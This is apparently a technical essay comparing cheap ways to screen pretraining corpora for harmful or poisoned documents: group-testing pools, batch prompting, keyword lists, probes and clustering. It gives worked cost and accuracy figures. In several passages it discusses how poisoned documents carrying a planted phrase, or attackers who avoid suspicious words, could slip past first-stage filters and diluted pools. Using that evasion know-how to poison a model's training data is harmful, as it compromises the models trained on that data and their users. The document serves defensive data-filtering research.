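In experiments, batch prompting has saved a lot of money when the texts are short. Pipal and colleagues cut token costs by about 84% by putting 100 tweets in each prompt. The number of calls fell by 99%, so counting calls would overstate the saving. In tests of Qwen3 models, Xu and colleagues found that instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of sorting single news stories by topic. With 16 stories per prompt, the instructions' share fell to 8.4%, which implies that the total cost fell by about 56%.

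Batching reduces running time less than cost. Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPack*, had language models tag the titles of online advertisements. Their instructions took 8,500 tokens and a typical title had about 12 words, so conditions were close to ideal for batching. With 20 titles per prompt, the cost on their main model fell by 89%, but processing was only 2.5 times as fast. The four models they tested ran 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast with batching.

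This is because the model still had to write a separate record for each title. It can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Storing the instructions made little difference to the time for the same reason. It did cut the cost sharply, and also batching the titles saved a further 52% to 57%. A screening classifier writes much less, perhaps one word per document, so its speed should depend more on how much it reads.

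Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, found even smaller gains when running five models on a laptop. Putting ten texts in each prompt gave median speedups of 1.23 to 1.86 times across 34 political science tasks, depending on the model.

The median speedup was 1.34 times for tasks with short instructions and 1.20 times for tasks with long ones. The formula predicts the opposite, because documents in a batch share the instructions, and longer instructions mean more shared text. Hilbig doesn't explain this. The software may have kept the processed instructions from one call to the next, in which case batching would save little, but that wouldn't explain why long instructions had the smaller speedup.

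Bigger batches can even take longer. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to sort 10,000 survey responses at Walmart into topics. Batches of 20 cost 70% less than the cheapest method that prompted with one response at a time. Going from 10 responses per prompt to 50 halved the cost, but the running time rose from 138 to 168 minutes and the failure rate from 2.9% to 41.5%.

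Batching may save much more with models that reason before they answer. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, question answering and other tasks. With 15 questions per prompt instead of one, the models wrote an average of 710 reasoning tokens per question, down from 2,950, and accuracy rose slightly. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens at Anthropic's current prices. If the same reduction applied to web pages, batching would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.5, compared with at most 1.5 from savings on input alone.

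That assumption may well not hold. Deciding whether an ordinary web page is harmful probably takes far less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so there would be less reasoning to cut. A model may also catch a disguised positive only when it thinks for longer.

### One bit or a label for every document

A pool test returns yes or no, so it yields at most one bit of information. A language model that has read 32 documents can also list the suspicious ones in the same answer. How much this adds depends on the prevalence. The table compares the two kinds of answer for pools of 32, assuming no errors.

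| Prevalence | Bits from a yes or no | Bits from a full list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| 8% | 0.36 | 12.9 |

At 8% prevalence, nearly every pool contains a positive, so a yes gives almost no information, but a list of which documents are positive is as useful as before. The counting bound, which limited the saving in checks to a factor of 12 at 1% and 2.5 at 8%, therefore applies only to yes-or-no answers. A model that labels every document in a pool of g correctly needs 1/g checks per document at any prevalence, so the first premise, that positives are rare, is no longer needed.

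The list could also replace the second round. For a million documents with 1,000 positives, Dorfman's scheme takes about 31,250 checks in each round. With a list, the developer would recheck only the documents on it, about 1,000 if the model makes few mistakes. This halves the number of checks but saves only about 4% of the tokens for web pages, because few pools reach the second round.

A test that names even one positive document is much more useful than one that only answers yes. Mirza, Karamchandani and Balachandran (2024), in *Cascaded Group Testing*, study tests that return the first positive item in a chosen order. The tester removes that item, tests the rest, and repeats, so finding K positives takes K tests, however large the collection. If a pool has at most two positives, two tests fixed in advance are enough to find them, one with the items in order and one with the order reversed.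 At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 5 in a million pools of 32 documents have more than two positives.

The classifier could also return a severity score. Aldridge and colleagues describe tropical group testing, where a test returns the level of the strongest positive in the pool. A classifier that rated the worst document in a pool from 0 to 10 would be roughly equivalent. If each document went into several pools, the developer could give it the lowest of those pools' ratings.

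More detailed answers can fail in more ways. Accuracy on batches varies widely between models, and some answers are unusable because the model returns the wrong format or invents a label. In Hilbig's tests, unusable answers were rare with one text per prompt. With ten texts per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the texts in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another. Both tasks had long, complicated instructions, so asking for a short list of suspect documents may be safer.

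A single bit is still the natural output when the classifier stops handling the documents separately after the first few steps. For example, a network that merges the features of several documents classifies only the mixture, unless it has a built-in way to tell the documents apart and recover separate labels, as in *DataMUX*. The fourth premise also comes closest to holding for these classifiers, because their later layers run once per pool. Ordinary group testing therefore fits merged documents much better than documents placed end to end in a prompt.

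Training a small model on each pool and testing its behaviour, in the manner of FedGT, also gives one answer per pool. But this saves no computation, because training a model on a text takes more computation than using the same model to read it. It would make sense only for poison that can't be detected by reading.

### Whether a person can judge a pile

People learn the instructions once, so F is close to zero for them and, by the formula, pooling saves almost nothing. A web page of 1,000 tokens has about 750 words and takes about three minutes to read, so 32 pages take over an hour and a half, whether the reader gives one verdict or 32.

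A reader can do better only by skipping text. That might work for harmful topics, since a page's title or website name often shows what it is about, and skimming a batch of recipes may be enough to clear it. It wouldn't work for a poisoned document that is ordinary apart from one planted phrase.

Pooling could still save people time, because Dorfman's scheme raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of a million documents with 1,000 positives, individual screening flags about 10,900 documents. If these are web pages, one person would need around 545 hours to read them. If errors are independent and there is no dilution, Dorfman's scheme with pools of 32 flags about 1,200, which would take about 60 hours to read.

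But the developer can get the same benefit without pools. Checking each of the 10,900 flagged pages a second time would add only 1% to the number of checks and leave about 900 pages to read. It would find as many positives as Dorfman's scheme, because both require the classifier to detect a positive twice.

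## Pooling compared with other ways to save checks

To avoid running a compute-heavy classifier on every document, developers commonly run a lighter test on the whole corpus and use the better classifier only on the documents the lighter test flags. Suppose the lighter test uses c units of compute per document and flags a share f of the documents, where one unit is the compute needed for one run of the better classifier. The average compute per document is then c + f units.

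Dorfman's scheme has the same form, with the check on the pool as the first test and f as the share of documents in positive pools. c is 1/g if we count checks, or 0.03 for pools of 32. If we count tokens, c is about 0.68 for web pages of 1,000 tokens with 500 tokens of instructions per check, because the model still reads every page. A keyword search uses almost no checks or tokens.

### A keyword list and a small classifier

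For the pipeline described at the start, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers containing the knowledge they wanted to remove. They dropped terms that were also common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Using this list, they cleared 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents. They ran ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with about 400 million parameters, on the other 34.5 million.

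The figure of 0.83% of training computation covers all the filtering work, and most of that was preparation.

| Job | Share of training computation |
|---|---|
| Labelling sample documents with a large model | 0.14% |
| Generating extra training examples | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on flagged documents | 0.25% |

Pooling could therefore save at most 0.25%, even if it eliminated all the work of the classifier's checks. The developer would still have to do the preparation, which might take more work with pooling because the classifier would have to learn to recognise a positive document in a pool.

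Without the keyword list, the classifier would have had to read the whole corpus. By the usual rule of thumb, that would have taken about 1.4% of the training computation, which is still small. The same rule suggests that the flagged documents, 8% of the total, contained about 17% of the text and so were about twice as long as average.

Pooling would reduce the classifier's computation but probably wouldn't save much time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or some 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training the model. At the speed the processors reached in training, the classifier's arithmetic would have taken fewer than 40 of those hours. Most of the time probably went to other work, such as searching for keywords or loading data, which pooling wouldn't speed up.

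The keyword list would save much more computation with a larger classifier. If the classifier were as large as the model being trained, running it on the whole corpus would take about a third of the training computation, and running it on only the flagged documents would take about 6%.

### How accurate the two stages were

O'Brien and colleagues measured the errors of the keyword list but give no error rates for the classifier. On a test set made up mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list flagged 98% of the documents with unwanted knowledge. Only 58% of the documents it flagged contained such knowledge, which implies a specificity of about 46%. The clean documents in this test were unusually hard to classify, since many were biology papers. On the real corpus the list flagged 8.42% of documents, so its specificity there was at least about 92%.

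The 98% may be too high for ordinary web pages, because the terms came from papers like those in the test. A blog post or forum answer could explain the same thing in plainer words.

Nobody measured either stage on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. O'Brien and colleagues examined samples of what the filters removed and think the false-positive rate is probably high. The removed documents included a news item about oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mention Covid-19. This was partly deliberate, since they preferred losing clean documents to keeping positive ones and set the classifier to remove any document scoring above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

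The second stage made surprisingly little difference. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on two versions of a test of the unwanted knowledge. A model trained without any of the documents flagged by the keyword list averaged 29.9%, and one trained with the two-stage filter averaged 30.5%. On general tests, the three models averaged 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.4%, respectively. For a topic like this, a developer who can accept losing 8% of the corpus may not need a classifier, pooled or not.

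### Probes as the first stage

A keyword list works only if the developer can name the words to search for. A more flexible first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes at Anthropic in 2025 for detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. The chatbot has to process each prompt anyway, so a probe on its activity adds almost no computation.

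Cunningham and colleagues' best low-computation probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the chatbot's computation. They retrained only the last layer of the chatbot's model as a classifier, and it worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. When they used either as a first stage and sent only suspicious prompts to a classifier as large as the chatbot, the computation needed fell by more than a factor of 10 without a significant loss of accuracy. Some two-stage versions were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

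Dilution affected the probes too. One version, which averaged the model's activity over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, because a short dangerous passage had little effect on the average over a long prompt. The better version scored each token, smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens, and took the highest value.

A probe requires more extra computation when it screens training data, because no model is reading the documents yet. The developer could run a small model just for this purpose, or the probe could use the activity of the model being trained, which has to process each document before it learns from it. The developer could then skip the learning step for any document the probe flagged. However, a model early in training might not recognise much. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford describe using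 a model's own representations during pretraining as an important direction for research.

A two-stage filter has the same weakness as Dorfman's scheme, because the better classifier never checks the documents that the first stage clears. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may only need to fool the weaker model. They didn't test their probes against people trying to evade them.

### One representative for many documents

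Clustering saves checks by having the expensive model review one item from each group of similar items, then giving the whole group the same label. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for finding sexual content in image ads. The system selected about 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days, or fewer than 0.1%, for review by a large model. Copying the labels to similar images doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

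The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model that didn't use a large language model, and with higher precision. But clustering accounted for only part of the thousandfold reduction. The system also removed duplicates and inactive ads, and it selected images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a history of them. Images that fitted none of these patterns were unlikely to reach the large model. Qiao and colleagues report that the system helped cut the number of times users saw a violating image ad by more than 15%, which suggests that it may have left many violations in place.

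With clustering, the model reads only one representative from each cluster, by itself. This avoids dilution and, unlike pooling, reduces the amount of reading. If clusters average 10 documents, the model reads a tenth of the corpus. Finding similar documents takes some computation, but much less than having a large model read them all.

Checking one representative per cluster is risky because the cluster's members may differ in the property being screened for. A poisoned copy of a Wikipedia article, identical to the original except for a planted phrase, would probably end up in the same cluster as clean copies and get their label. But clustering is more useful when an attacker plants hundreds of near-identical documents, because detecting one exposes the rest. Wrongly clearing the representative would also clear them all, so checking two or three members of each large cluster would be sensible.

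Clustering probably saves fewer checks on training data than on advertisements, because advertisers constantly reuse the same images, while developers often remove duplicates from a corpus first. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, started from a deduplicated dataset.

### How much the errors matter to the trained model

Developers care about how missed documents and false flags affect the trained model, not just how many there are. Rathi and Radford measured this effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology. Some of their filters removed whole documents, and others removed individual tokens.

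One experiment tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some decisions of a token classifier that disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases did less additional damage.

Rathi and Radford also made a poor classifier useful by lowering its threshold so that it removed nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. Models trained on the remaining text learned little medicine, and the larger ones could still learn other subjects. But more aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything, so this method works best for a developer with plenty of data and computing power.

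Pooling dilutes positive documents, so the classifier misses more of them. It also reduces false flags, but those do less harm in this setting. Lowering the classifier's threshold has the opposite effect, so a developer who pools should lower it for pools, even though this sends more of them to the second round.

The evidence on which classifier to train is less clear. When Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on labels from a much smaller one, the larger classifier was better than the smaller one at judging tokens but consistently worse at judging documents. A developer with a weak document classifier therefore can't count on using its labels to train a better one. With good labels, their document classifier reached an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) of 0.94. Specialisation mattered more than size for judging tokens, where a probe on two small models trained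 partly on medical papers outperformed one on ModernBERT-Large. This suggests that a good first stage can run on fairly little compute.

A developer can also use the documents that a filter finds as negative examples in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by how medical they were and removed the top of the ranking, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the highest-scoring quarter of the removed text. To bring the largest model up to an unfiltered model's level in medicine, an attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone.

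The treatment also weakened the model's performance on medical text that wasn't among the negative examples. This might partly make up for harmful documents that a filter misses, as long as they resemble the ones it finds. But the treatment requires a score for every document, or at least for enough of them to pick out the clearest cases, and a negative result on a pool of 32 doesn't rank the documents in it.

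### Five methods on the same corpus

We can compare the methods on an example set of a million web pages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are positive. We assume that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, that its errors are independent, and that there is no dilution. Each page has 1,000 tokens, and the instructions have 500.

For the pooled scheme, *Group Testing for SARS-CoV-2 Allows for Up to 10-Fold Efficiency Increase* gives the overall sensitivity as Se², since the classifier has to detect a positive twice. The chance that the scheme wrongly flags a clean document is

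$$(1-\mathrm{Sp})\,P_{g-1}$$

where P with subscript g − 1 is the probability that a pool of g − 1 random documents tests positive. The document's own pool must test positive first, either because of its other members or by mistake, and then the check on the document itself must be wrong.

| Method | Positives found | Clean pages flagged | Checks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check each | 900 | 29,970 | 1,000,000 | 1.50 billion |
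| One check each, flagged pages checked again | 810 | 900 | 1,030,900 | 1.55 billion |
| Pools of 32, then single checks | 810 | 1,700 | 88,700 | 1.10 billion |
| Keyword list, then single checks | 882 | 2,500 | 84,200 | 0.13 billion |
| Batch prompting, 32 pages per prompt | 900 | 29,970 | 31,250 | 1.02 billion |

The keyword list in this example flags 8.42% of the pages and catches 98% of the positives, the rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured. The list is the only method that greatly reduces the number of tokens. If the flagged pages are twice as long as average, as they seem to have been in that study, the total rises from 0.13 billion to about 0.21 billion tokens, still about a fifth of the total for pooling.

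Pooling uses 91% fewer checks than checking every page once, but only 27% fewer tokens. It also flags nearly twice as many clean pages as rechecking the flagged pages does. About half of these wrongly flagged pages shared a pool with a real positive, so a single error was enough to flag them.

Storing the instructions at the discount described earlier would remove the rest of pooling's advantage in this example. Checking every page once would then cost the equivalent of 1.05 billion tokens, while pooling would cost 1.06 billion. Pooling would cost slightly more because 3% of the clean pools test positive and the classifier has to reread their pages.

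Batch prompting takes the fewest checks, but it leaves nearly 30,000 clean pages flagged. Checking the flagged pages again individually would bring the total to 62,100 checks and 1.06 billion tokens, with 810 positives found and about 900 clean pages flagged. Pooling finds the same number of positives but is worse on every other count. This comparison assumes that the model labels 32 pages in one prompt as accurately as it labels one, which may not be true of pages this long.

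### When a pool hides some of the positives

Suppose that dilution lowers the sensitivity for pools of 32 from 0.9 to 0.6, while the sensitivity of single checks stays the same. Pooling then finds 540 positives instead of 810. It flags about 1,400 clean pages and takes 79,200 checks and 1.09 billion tokens. The number of checks falls by about 11%, but only because pools whose positives are missed don't get a second round.

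Whether documents are first pooled or filtered by a method such as a keyword list, the same classifier makes the final check, so the method whose first stage catches more positives finds more overall. With a pool sensitivity of 0.9, the keyword list has to catch at least 90% of the positives to find as many as pooling. With a pool sensitivity of 0.6, it has to catch only 60%.

For a harmful topic with its own vocabulary, a list or a small trained classifier can probably do that. For poisoned documents, either one might catch almost none, because the developer doesn't know which words to look for. Pooling has an advantage there because the capable model processes every document in the first round, and batch prompting has the same advantage. If batch prompting's sensitivity also fell to 0.6, it would find 600 positives, or 540 after a second check on each flagged page.

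If the classifier's errors are persistent rather than independent, both rechecking and pooling without dilution find more than 810 positives, as explained earlier.

### Using cheap scores to form pools

A developer can combine pooling with a test that takes little compute. The developer can use the test's result as each document's starting probability, then put suspicious documents in small pools and unsuspicious ones in large pools. Statisticians call this informative Dorfman testing.

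In the example, the keyword list flags 84,200 pages, of which 980 (1.16%) are positive. At that prevalence, the best pool size is about 10. The other 915,800 pages contain only 20 positives, or about one in 46,000, so they can go into pools of 100, the largest the classifier can handle.

| Pages | Pool size | Positives found | Checks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the list | 10 | 794 | 19,000 | 0.10 billion |
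| Cleared by the list | 100 | 16 | 38,400 | 0.96 billion |
| Both groups | | 810 | 57,400 | 1.07 billion |

With no dilution, this method finds as many positives as putting everything in pools of 32 and takes 35% fewer checks, but it uses only 3% fewer tokens. Nearly all the tokens come from pages that the list had cleared, and reading those pages finds just 16 more positives.

Skipping those pages would be an easy decision if the developer were sure the list catches 98% of the positives. If it catches only half, the cleared pages contain 500 positives, and pooling them would find about 405. Pooling a random sample of the cleared pages first would be a reasonable compromise. In a sample of 100,000 pages, the tester would expect to find about two positives if the list catches 98% and about 44 if it catches half.

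Some groups may be better left unpooled. *A proactive/reactive mass screening approach with uncertain symptomatic cases* describes a medical screening method that allows for test errors and divides a limited number of tests among groups with different levels of risk, using individual tests or Dorfman's pooling scheme as appropriate. A developer could use the same approach to check the highest-scoring documents individually, pool the middle range, and leave the lowest-scoring documents unchecked when the budget runs out.

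These methods require the probability that each document is harmful, but a classifier's score isn't a probability. *Modelling the utility of group testing for public health surveillance*, for example, assumes that the tester knows each person's probability of infection. A document with a score of 0.3 might have a 30% or a 0.3% chance of being harmful. To find out, the developer has to label a sample of documents from each range of scores and count the harmful ones. Like random audits, this is practical for harmful topics but not for poison.

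An attacker can also disguise a document by avoiding suspicious words. The document then gets a low score from the quick first test and goes into one of the largest pools, where dilution is likely to be worst, so the documents that are hardest to detect get the least sensitive checks. Basing the starting probabilities partly on where a document came from could help limit this. Pages that anyone can edit could go into small pools however harmless they look, and large pools could be kept for sources that an outsider would find hard to alter.
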